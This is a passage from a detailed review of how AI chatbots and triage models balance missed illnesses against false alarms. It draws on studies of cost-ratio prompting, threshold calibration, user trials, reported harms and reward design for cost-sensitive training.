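Liu and colleagues used a stricter test on four older open-weight models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models had to classify 768 women's risk of diabetes as high or low. The prompts stated 11 cost ratios from 1:20 to 20:1, each in three wordings. The original wording compared "the cost of a false negative" with that of a false positive. The second said that missing a patient was X times as costly as flagging someone who would stay well. The third called a missed diagnosis "X-fold more serious than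 an unnecessary alert".

Their *mirror test* checks whether a model responds in opposite directions when opposite errors become worse. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 lowers the correct threshold from 33% to 5%, so the model should lean more towards "high". Changing it from 1:2 to 1:20 raises the threshold from 67% to 95%, so the model should lean more towards "low". Liu and colleagues measured this as the log-odds of "high" against "low" as the model's next word. A model passed if the log-odds moved the right way for most patients in both cases. The table shows five of the 12 combinations of model and wording.

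| Model and wording | Change when misses become worse (should be positive) | Change when false alarms become worse (should be negative) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Qwen 32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 | Yes |
| Qwen 7B, original | +0.27 | +0.27 | No |
| Llama 70B, third | −0.14 | −0.22 | No |
| Qwen 32B, third | −1.45 | +0.08 | No |

Only the first two combinations passed. Qwen 7B's results moved by the same amount in both columns, as if it were responding to the larger number regardless of which error it described. Qwen 32B passed with the original wording but failed with the third, where its results moved in the right direction for only two of the 768 women as missed diagnoses became more serious.

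A model could pass the mirror test by luck, because the test compares only two ratios on each side. The *coherence test* therefore checks whether the log-odds for each patient tend to rise and fall in the right order across all five ratios on each side. In the two combinations that passed the mirror test, the order was right on both sides for 78% of patients with Llama 70B and 85% with Qwen 32B. In nine of the other ten combinations, it was right for fewer than 38%.

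The total of two out of 12 depends partly on which ratios are compared. When Liu and colleagues compared 10:1 with 2:1 and 1:10 with 1:2, Llama 70B's average shifts had the correct signs in all three wordings. That raises the total to four, so most of the 12 combinations still failed.

The failures don't seem to come from missing information. Liu and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the models' internal activity at the stage where the answer was forming. The classifier could identify the women with diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods can from the same records (AUC 0.81 to 0.83). It could also identify which error the prompt had called worse, though partly because the prompts used different words.

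The failure seems to lie in combining the two. If a model correctly represented how bad each kind of error is, its internal activity should change in roughly opposite ways when misses become worse and when false alarms become worse. In Llama 70B, most of the change was the same in both cases. These are correlations, so they can't show which part of the computation fails.

### Why the two experiments disagree

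Model strength probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, while the triage experiment included some of the best models available in mid-2026. Model age alone doesn't explain the difference, though. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small recent models from Google and Alibaba on 20 datasets. Before special training, which helped substantially, these models often acted against their own stated probabilities and changed those probabilities when the prompt mentioned payoffs.

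Whether a model reasons before answering also matters. Liu and colleagues tested no reasoning models and required an immediate one-word answer. The configurations that barely responded in the triage experiment were also small models without reasoning, so the two studies agree on this point.

The difference between the tasks makes the results of Liu and colleagues look somewhat worse than they are. They asked whether a woman's risk was high or low, which doesn't depend on the cost of an error, so a model could sensibly ignore the stated costs. The triage prompt asked what the patient should do and told the model to minimise expected cost, which left much less room for interpretation.

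The sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, because all three versions mean the same thing and a hospital's staff might write any of them. The triage experiment used only one wording for the costs and one for the threshold. Testing the stronger models with several paraphrases would show whether they still have this weakness.

### Choosing a threshold from local cases

A hospital that can't rely on a model to follow stated costs can apply the threshold itself. Yamin and colleagues propose that local clinicians review a sample of cases, decide which needed emergency care and choose a cost ratio. The hospital would then ask the model for a probability for each case, try every possible threshold and keep the one that results in the least total harm. For later patients, it can compare the model's probability with that threshold or state the equivalent cost ratio in the prompt.

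The best threshold can be far from the textbook value. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for the risk of death in hospital for 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died. Its estimates ranked the patients fairly well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.87. The researchers then chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity. With 349 survivors and 86 deaths, this treats a missed death as about four times as bad as a false alarm, so the best threshold for calibrated probabilities would be about 20%. The chosen threshold was 16% for a statistical model trained on patients from the same hospitals, but between 74% and 88% for ChatGPT.

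With the simplest prompt, ChatGPT gave 44% of the survivors a risk of at least 50%, so a 20% threshold would have flagged at least that many. The prompt asked for a "relative" likelihood and covered all the patients at once, which may have made the numbers less like real probabilities. When Kuo and colleagues added example patients to the prompt, all of whom had died, the share of survivors given a risk of at least 50% rose to 62%, while the AUC hardly changed. A threshold chosen for one prompt can therefore be wrong for another, and a hospital would need to recheck it whenever the prompt or the model changes.

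Wang and colleagues set a confidence threshold without using local cases. They calculated it from the penalty and skipped every question on which a model's stated confidence fell below it. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but all still scored below the zero that a model gets for never answering. The models were so overconfident that a threshold based on the penalty alone let through too many wrong answers. A threshold chosen from a sample of checked answers could at least have avoided a negative score on that sample.

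As with the benchmarks, whoever sets the threshold has to correct for an unrealistic base rate. If half the reviewed cases are emergencies but only 2% of the hospital's patients have one, a threshold chosen for a 5:1 ratio is right for 245:1 instead. The thresholds that Yamin and colleagues calculated have the same problem, since emergencies made up 11% of the cases in their main test and 51% in the broader one.

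The claim that a "modest sample" of cases would be enough seems optimistic for high cost ratios, where the best threshold depends on the few emergencies to which the model gives the lowest estimates. If 5% of patients have emergencies, 500 reviewed cases contain about 25 emergencies. A sample that small would miss the most dangerous errors about 60% of the time if the model gives a dangerously low estimate to one emergency in 50.

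A consumer chatbot has no single hospital to supply the cases, so its developer would need follow-up data from users in many places.

### A cautious model against two specialists

Separating caution from ranking also helps compare a model with doctors. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) studied 216 patients at a Turkish hospital who had bled from a burst artery in the brain. In the days after such a bleed, part of the brain can lose blood flow, which happened to 60 of the patients. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists rated each patient's risk of this complication as low, moderate or high from the records available on days 1, 3 and 5.

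The researchers counted a "low" rating for a patient who went on to have the complication as false reassurance.

| Records used | GPT-5.5 | First specialist | Second specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 7 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 3 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 2 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The model gave less false reassurance than the specialists at every stage because it rated fewer people as low risk. Among the patients who stayed free of the complication, 30.5% of its ratings were "low", compared with about 53% of the specialists'. It didn't rank patients better than the specialists did. Its AUC was 0.70 to 0.75, and theirs were 0.71 to 0.76.

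These figures give a rough price for the extra caution. Over the three stages, the model gave 13 fewer false reassurances than the first specialist and 24 fewer than the second, and about 95 more false alarms than either. If a "low" rating means no extra monitoring, the model's ratings are better when a missed complication is more than about seven times as bad as needless monitoring, judged against the first specialist, or four times as bad, judged against the second. (This counts each patient three times, so the numbers are less certain than they look.)

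Ay and colleagues also plotted decision curves from the model's and the specialists' probabilities, and the curves largely overlapped. A decision curve applies the same threshold to everyone's probabilities, so it removes most of the difference in how cautiously each uses the word "low". The specialists could probably have matched the model's low rate of false reassurance by calling fewer patients low risk, with about as many false alarms as the model.

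The model's probabilities were much better calibrated than those in the study by Kuo and colleagues. Among patients with a definite outcome, 30% had the complication, and the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity was close to that, at 32% to 35%. The two studies used different ChatGPT models, prompts and outcomes, so good calibration in one setting does not guarantee it in another.

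GPT-5.5 also gave a confidence score with each rating, but these scores were much less useful. They averaged about 74% when the rating was right and 73% when it was wrong, so a doctor could hardly use them to decide which "low" ratings to check.

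## Trials and field studies of people using the advice

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. A person with a sore calf has to understand what the answer recommends, decide whether to follow it, and then see a doctor or stay home. The outcome also depends on what is wrong with the leg. Benchmarks score only the answer, so they count every false reassurance as a missed illness and every false alarm as a wasted trip.

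Suppose a missed illness is 20 times as bad as a needless visit. False reassurance causes a missed illness only if the person would otherwise have gone to a doctor, and a false alarm causes a needless visit only if they would otherwise have stayed home. The table shows the average harm per error for three invented groups of readers.

| Ill people whom reassurance keeps home | Well people whom a warning sends to a doctor | Harm per false reassurance | Harm per false alarm | Effective cost ratio |
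|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 9 | 0.45 | 20:1 |
| 60% | 30% | 12 | 0.3 | 40:1 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 0.6 | 10:1 |

These ratios compare the harms of the two errors, each measured against giving no answer. Putting 40:1 into the threshold formula would be a mistake, because people follow correct answers at the same rates as wrong ones. In the second row, warning people instead of reassuring them raises the share who see a doctor by 90 percentage points, 30 because of the warning and 60 because they were not reassured. If that is true of ill and well people alike, the benefit of warning ill people and the harm of warning well people both shrink by a tenth, and the right threshold is still the one for 20:1.

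The threshold changes if ill and well people respond differently to the advice. Many ill people may get worse and see a doctor whatever the chatbot told them. If the choice of answer affects what 90% of well people do but only 45% of ill people, the ratio used to set the threshold falls to 10:1.

### Trials with invented patients

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a preregistered trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each person worked through up to two of ten invented cases, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five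 options for care, from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right option for each case.

Given the full case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

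People in all four groups tended to choose too little care. GPT-4o users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was small enough to be chance. These chatbots therefore did not clearly reassure or alarm people more than a web search did. Each group gave only 600 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a five-point difference in accuracy.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users listed one in their final answers only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

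Participants also left out relevant information at the start of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read. In another comparison, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, though Bean and colleagues treat the different answers as inconsistency. GPT-4o's worse mistake was probably failing to ask the first person how the headache began.

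A language model playing the patient didn't reproduce these problems. It chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and its results only weakly predicted which cases real people found hard.

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reviews this trial and the ChatGPT Health test and concludes that patients shouldn't use public language models for triage. The trial alone doesn't support avoiding them when choosing where to seek care, since people without a chatbot did no better. It also can't show what frightened people do about their own symptoms, or how people fare with current models.

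A smaller trial shows that people's caution can shift while their accuracy stays the same. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 people in Germany a case written by a real patient. Each person chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw a reply from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

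| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Cases for a doctor | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
| Self-care cases | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

ChatGPT's advice left its readers' accuracy almost unchanged, but they recognised five more emergencies and chose needless care in ten more self-care cases. That result is better overall if a missed emergency is more than twice as bad as a needless visit. Ada's readers recognised more emergencies and chose needless care less often. There were so few emergencies that the gains in recognising them could be due to chance with both tools. Of the people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's reply, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less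 urgent care. After using Ada, 32 chose more urgent care and 48 chose less.

Kopka and colleagues also report how often people in the trial followed right and wrong advice, which should give the percentages needed to calculate the effective cost ratio. But those figures can't all be correct, because they include 170 people who started with a wrong choice and then got correct advice from Ada, while only 141 people in the Ada group started with a wrong choice.

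### What Ada's users did next

The ESSENCE study, reported in *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,470 adults with real symptoms who used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private hospital network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Users stated what they planned to do, once before the assessment and again after reading Ada's report. The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed people who had none.

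A third of users changed their plans after reading Ada's report, and the share who were unsure what to do fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. A panel of three CUF doctors reviewed 385 people's visits outside the emergency department and judged what level of care each person had needed. Of these people, 29.8% had planned to seek the appropriate level before using Ada, and 64.4% received it afterwards.

Ada's advice probably explains only a small part of that gain. Straight after reading the report, 35.3% had an appropriate plan, up from 30.0%. The rest came later, after the app had shown people links for booking appointments, including same-day ones. Many had planned to see a specialist and saw a primary care doctor instead, perhaps more because of which appointments were available than because of how they understood their symptoms. Some would have changed their plans anyway as they got better or worse,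 but the study had no control group, so it couldn't measure how many.

Among people whose plans and behaviour were both known, 13.4% had planned to go to an emergency department and 21.2% went, although the paper's discussion describes a reduction in emergency visits. The 21.2% is probably too high for users in general, because CUF automatically recorded visits to its own emergency departments, while people who stayed home were counted only if they answered the email. The increase may have been a good thing, since the doctors judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who hadn't originally planned to go.

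For false reassurance, the most relevant group is the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit. Of these, 37 went elsewhere or stayed home. The doctors could judge 29 of them and thought 27 had been right to avoid the emergency department. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected broken wrist. Ada had told both to seek emergency care. Neither followed this advice, but a test of Ada's answers alone would have scored both cases as successes.

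Cotte and colleagues also report that 5 of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than planned later needed emergency observation, while 13 of the 132 who went straight to the emergency department had to return. This is weak evidence of safety because people who go straight to an emergency department are usually sicker. Most of the 207 had also never planned an emergency visit, and had switched, for example, from a specialist to a primary care doctor.

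The study was likely to miss people whom Ada had falsely reassured. The researchers didn't know what 749 of the 1,470 users did. The doctors couldn't assess the 50 known to have stayed home, because they had no clinical notes for them. CUF asks for a large deposit before admitting a patient, so many people who need a hospital bed go to public hospitals, whose records the researchers couldn't see. Users also had to share their report with a CUF doctor to take part, which put off people who meant to stay home. Among all 16,158 people who completed an assessment, the share planning to look after themselves rose from 13.7% to 16.9%, but the researchers followed up only those who joined the study.

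Ada recommended self-care or a pharmacist to 178 participants. Even if researchers had followed up with all of them and found that every one was fine, the true rate of false reassurance could still have been as high as 1.7%.

Six of the 11 authors worked for Ada and four for CUF, which sells the appointments the app offers. An Ada employee did the statistical analysis, and CUF's statisticians audited it. The German research ministry paid for the study, with EU money. These interests are a reason to give the reported numbers more weight than the discussion, which is more favourable.

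### Chats with a doctor watching

Google tested a medical chatbot called AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). A doctor watched every chat and had instructions to stop it if, for example, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, but no doctor had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

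Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, and the threshold for a stop was high. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that The Lancet has since published the study with 98 patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats.

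The design also made false reassurance much less dangerous than it would be at home. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, the supervising doctor corrected errors straight after the chat, and every patient had an appointment within days. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a chatbot would do alone, but it suggests that using one only after the patient has booked a visit could reduce the harm from false reassurance.

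Hospitals also use AI to help staff decide whom to see first. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. They projected that, per 10,000 emergency visits, AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses and cause 45 to 120 extra false alarms. That is about 1 to 10 extra false alarms for each miss avoided, depending on where in each range the true figures fall, which looks acceptable by most of the ratios that doctors and guideline committees use to weigh false alarms against misses. But these projections rest on assumed base rates and thresholds, and Ashour and El-Banna conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show better outcomes for patients.

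### What users report

Surveys cover far more people than these studies, but they rely on users' own accounts. The Gallup survey that found 14% of recent users had skipped a visit asked whether people "did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" because of AI advice, according to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*. The question was well chosen because it excludes people who would have stayed home anyway. There may be many of them, since Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit and 16% because they couldn't get access to a provider. False reassurance does less additional harm to someone who had no way of seeing a doctor.

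Two other polls suggest that reassurance often changes what people do. About a fifth of chatbot users in a UK poll decided against a consultation because of something a chatbot had told them, according to Health Tech World's *‘Highly concerning’ poll reveals one in seven preferring AI*. eMarketer's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) reports a May survey for eHealth, which sells health insurance. In that survey, 37% of US users said AI advice had led them not to get care, and 30% said it had led them to get it.

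The 37% and 30% are shares of all users, so they can't be used directly to calculate the effective cost ratio. That calculation needs the share of reassured people who stayed home and the share of warned people who sought care. If a chatbot reassured three times as many people as it warned, the survey results would mean that people followed warnings at a far higher rate than reassurance. None of the polls shows how many of the people who stayed home were ill.

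The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), a summary labelled as AI-generated, records that a 37-year-old Irish man put off seeing a doctor about a sore throat after ChatGPT told him cancer was unlikely. He had late-stage cancer of the oesophagus. Storyboard18's *When Chatbots replace Doctors* quotes him as saying that this "probably cost me a couple of months". Cancer is unlikely in most men of 37 with a sore throat, so ChatGPT's statement may have been accurate as a probability and still have been bad advice, because even a small risk of cancer can justify seeing a doctor. The report does not show whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed his prognosis.

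The Florida lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism alleges that the man put off care as his symptoms got worse and followed ChatGPT's advice to stay largely immobile, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT should never substitute for medical care. If the allegation is true, the advice delayed his treatment, and the immobility also raised his risk of clots.

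mivision's *ChatGPT Query Leads to Hospitalisation* (2025) describes another case, which involved neither false reassurance nor a false alarm. A 60-year-old man wanted to cut chloride out of his diet, and ChatGPT reportedly told him that bromide could replace it. The doctors who published the case noted that the swap was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. After three months he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and doctors admitted him to a psychiatric hospital.

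Such cases can't show how common the harm is. About 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so even one serious injury per ten million people would produce 30 a week. The cases also can't show the balance between false reassurance and false alarm, because an unnecessary visit to a doctor rarely makes the news, while a late cancer diagnosis can.

There is even less evidence on needless hospital trips. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* quotes an ambulance worker on Reddit who described taking a patient to hospital because an AI had frightened them, and who worried that someone nearby in real danger might have to wait. Such delays are a plausible harm to other people, but this is one person's account.

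### When people stop listening to warnings

Repeated false alarms could make people ignore a real one, as may happen with mammograms. Neither trial followed people through a series of warnings, nor did ESSENCE. The nearest evidence comes from interviews that Kopka and colleagues held with 24 other people. One participant dismissed ChatGPT's suggestion to see a doctor as something he could have read in a printed guide, because it didn't reflect the details he had given. Others found the list of possible causes so confusing that they decided to see a doctor quickly.

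A rough calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that someone acts on a later warning by 10 percentage points, and one in 50 of these people later gets a warning about a real emergency. Each false alarm then causes an extra 0.002 missed emergencies. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, counting these extra misses makes the false alarm only 4% worse. If it is 500 times as bad, counting them makes the false alarm twice as bad, so the effective ratio is 250:1. Under these assumptions, the effective ratio can't exceed 500:1, however bad a missed emergency is. People who want a chatbot to be extremely cautious therefore have the most reason to find out whether false alarms make users ignore later warnings.

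### Calling back the people who stayed home

Researchers can identify falsely reassured people by contacting users after they get advice. In *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (2018), triage nurses phoned 126 people who had used an app to decide whether to call a doctor. The app had told 43 people not to call, and the nurses thought 14 of them should have. It had also told ten people to call who didn't need to.

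Of the 126 people, 87 needed a doctor's advice. The app's sensitivity was 84%, so it wrongly told 14 of them not to call. It correctly told 29 of the other 39 that they didn't need to call. If a missed call is more than about twice as bad as a needless one, it would have been better for everyone to call than to follow the app.

The nurses' judgement isn't a perfect standard either. *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients* cites three studies in which telephone triage under-triaged 11% to 18% of cases. A stronger design would also check medical records a few weeks later.

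A chatbot developer could do this on a much larger scale by picking a random sample of users whom the chatbot had told to stay home and asking them to take a call from a nurse the next day. If 1% of them needed urgent care, 2,000 completed calls would find about 20 such people, enough to put the rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. The researchers would also have to trace the people who didn't pick up, since some of them might be in hospital.

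## Training objectives that price the two errors differently

Developers shape a chatbot's answers partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a grader gives each one a score (the *reward*), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for the correct level of urgency and 0 for any other. The model then earns the most reward on average by always naming the most likely level. For the sore calf in the earlier four-level example, it would recommend resting at home, even though that option has the highest expected harm.

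### A reward that follows the threshold rule

A developer can put the cost ratio into the reward instead. Suppose the model gets +1 for sending an ill person to care, −*w* for sending a well person, and 0 for telling anyone to stay home. If the chance of illness is *p*, sending the person has an expected reward of *p* − *w*(1 − *p*), and keeping them home has an expected reward of 0. The model therefore earns more by sending them whenever

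*p* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

Setting *w* to 1/*r* gives the familiar threshold of 1/(1 + *r*). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, *w* is 0.1 and the threshold is 9.1%. The average reward per person then equals the net benefit, so maximising the reward also maximises net benefit.

False reassurance scores 0 here, which is still 1 less than the model would have scored for a referral. A developer could instead use −*r* for false reassurance, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for correct advice. The best decisions would be the same, though at 500:1 a rare penalty of 500 would probably make training erratic.

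Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose scoring of the same form for factual questions. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence target *t* in the question, then giving 1 point for a right answer, −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. This is the referral reward with *w* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 9 at a target of 90% and 3 at 75%, although the paper prints 2 for 75%, apparently by mistake.

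In health advice, the risky answer is usually the reassuring one, and "I can't tell, so see a doctor" is the way to abstain. With a target of 90%, correct reassurance would earn 1 point, false reassurance would lose 9 and any referral would earn 0. The model should then reassure people only if it is more than 90% sure that they are well, which is the right rule if false reassurance is nine times as bad as a needless referral. A needless referral has no explicit penalty, but the model misses the point it would have earned for correct reassurance.

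*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version in which a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. Rescaling doesn't change the best decisions, but it caps rewards at 1, so questions with very high targets don't dominate training.

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect real harms, but that this is impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary targets, as long as the instructions state them. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which only has to test whether a model can follow the target it is given. It is less reasonable for a health chatbot, because the ratio it uses between the penalties for the two errors affects how many illnesses it misses.

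### How training can lose the price

Even a correct reward can fail to produce the intended caution. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model answers the same case several times. Training subtracts the average reward for that case from each answer's reward, then usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. This division can remove the intended ratio between the penalties for false reassurance and false alarm.

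Suppose the ratio is 10:1 and half of the model's answers to each case recommend a doctor. For an ill person, the rewards are 1 and 0, which become +1 and −1 after scaling. For a well person, they are −0.1 and 0, which become −1 and +1. The false alarm now counts as much as the false reassurance, and the model learns to act as if the threshold were 50%. (With four levels of advice, the scaling would preserve the relative costs of different errors on one case, but not between cases.)

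In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a diagnostic model with a related method but never divide by less than 0.125. In the example, that floor would shrink the well person's scaled rewards to −0.4 and +0.4 and restore a ratio of 2.5:1, but not 10:1. A developer could drop the division, though this lowered accuracy on solvable cases by 1.9 percentage points in Zhan and colleagues' tests. Another fix is to show the model each ill person's case ten times as often.

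### Building the cost in or setting the threshold later

Repeating the ill people's cases is an old idea. Most learning methods aim for accuracy and so use a threshold of 50%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for changing the mix of training cases to get a different threshold. To reach 1/(1 + *r*), a developer multiplies the number of well people by 1/*r*, either by discarding cases or by giving each one less weight. When *r* is 10, ten well people count as much as one ill person.

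Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are, because changing the mix of training examples had little effect on the standard methods of the time. The next steps are to estimate probabilities and then calculate the best decision from those probabilities and the severity of each type of error.

Later work mostly supports this advice for ordinary classifiers. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs in one domain. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, so none offered a better trade-off between misses and false alarms than the others. Pfohl and colleagues (2022), cited by Flores and colleagues, concluded that ordinary training followed by recalibration gives the highest net benefit.

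A separate threshold also makes it easier to adapt to a new base rate. Suppose a model learned from cases of which 20% were emergencies, and it gives someone a 30% risk. If only 2% of real users have an emergency, Elkan's correction lowers that risk to 3.4%. With a 10:1 weighting, this moves the person from well above the threshold to well below it. The correction takes one line of arithmetic, whereas a model trained with the weighting built in would need retraining. The correction assumes that emergencies look the same among real users as in the training cases, and that non-emergencies do too.

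The same flexibility helps when users' circumstances differ. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the right threshold changes from one payment to the next. Similarly, a person who lives three hours from a hospital needs a different threshold from someone who lives next door. A model trained on the penalties that Gabriel and Olawuyi chose for Nigerian health centres would limit referrals to avoid crowding hospitals just as much in places with spare beds.

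The main argument for weighting the two errors differently in training is that a chatbot gives advice in prose, so there is no number to compare with a threshold unless the developer adds a separate step. Training can also concentrate a small model's limited ability on the cases near the threshold, as it seems to have done for the tamoxifen model with the 2% threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar result for language models from Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in which models each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high.

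An external threshold also depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4, now an old model, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Moon tested recalibrated probabilities from small open models on trivia questions. At a 75% target, a threshold fitted on one set of questions did worse on another set than telling the models they could reply "I abstain". A hospital that used another hospital's calibration could have the same problem.

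Some researchers try to combine the two designs by training one model to follow any target given in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty gives a model only one operating point, and that an earlier project had to train a separate model for each penalty. The paper reports that its method gives fine control over the target and needs no later calibration.

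Moon's results were less encouraging. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on two stated thresholds didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but still departed too often from the rule it had learned. None of this work tested health advice, where the thresholds are more extreme and the right answer is often in dispute.

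A separate threshold looks like the better choice for a hospital that can collect local cases. A consumer chatbot could use one too, by estimating the risk, choosing the level of urgency from that estimate and then writing the answer. The developer would still have to train the model to convey that level in its answer.

### What happened when researchers raised the penalty

The clearest evidence on penalizing the two errors differently during training comes from a hospital classifier rather than a chatbot. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to assign emergency department patients to five levels of urgency from their vital signs, other intake data and a short description of the complaint. The main dataset covers 418,100 visits. The training penalty grows with the number of levels the model is off by, and the researchers varied how much more under-triage counted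 than over-triage. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Penalty ratio | Under-triage | Over-triage | Macro-F1 | Extra over-triage per under-triage avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | 0.744 | – |
| 2:1 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 0.743 | 0.7 |
| 3:1 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 0.742 | 0.8 |
| 5:1 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 0.734 | 2.1 |

The trade-off for extra safety grows at each step. The same happened in a second dataset, where the trade-offs for the three steps were 0.6, 0.9 and 1.9. Macro-F1 barely changes while under-triage falls by more than a third. Someone choosing a model by macro-F1 would pick the 1:1 version, which scores 0.01 higher but misses the most urgent cases.

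Each of the first two steps reduces under-triage by more than it increases over-triage. The total error rate falls from 25.6% for the 1:1 model to 24.7% for the 3:1 model, so the 3:1 model would be better even if both errors were equally bad.

Qiang and colleagues chose 3:1 as a practical compromise, but the 5:1 model does less harm even when under-triage is counted as three times as bad as over-triage. Its errors add up to 42.5 units of harm per 100 patients, compared with 43.9 for the 3:1 model. This is probably because the training objective also includes, among other terms, an ordinary classification loss, which treats the two errors equally and so pulls the model back towards 1:1. A developer who wants a model to behave as if under-triage were three times as bad may therefore have to train it with a higher ratio and check the result.

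(These sums count every error as one level and assume that both percentages are shares of all patients. The average penalty that the paper reports for the 3:1 model, 0.406, is slightly lower than that would imply, so the exact exchange rates are uncertain.)

These ratios are lower than those doctors and patients accept for missed illnesses. The difference is partly justified because patients the classifier under-triages are already in hospital, where staff may notice if they get worse.

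### A small bonus for catching emergencies

Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, left the language model unchanged and improved the program around it. A model repeatedly rewrote the program's prompts, voting rules and other steps, and the best-scoring versions survived to the next round. For a set of 45 vignettes, the score gave 85% of the weight to accuracy and 15% to emergency recall, which is the share of emergencies the program recognises.

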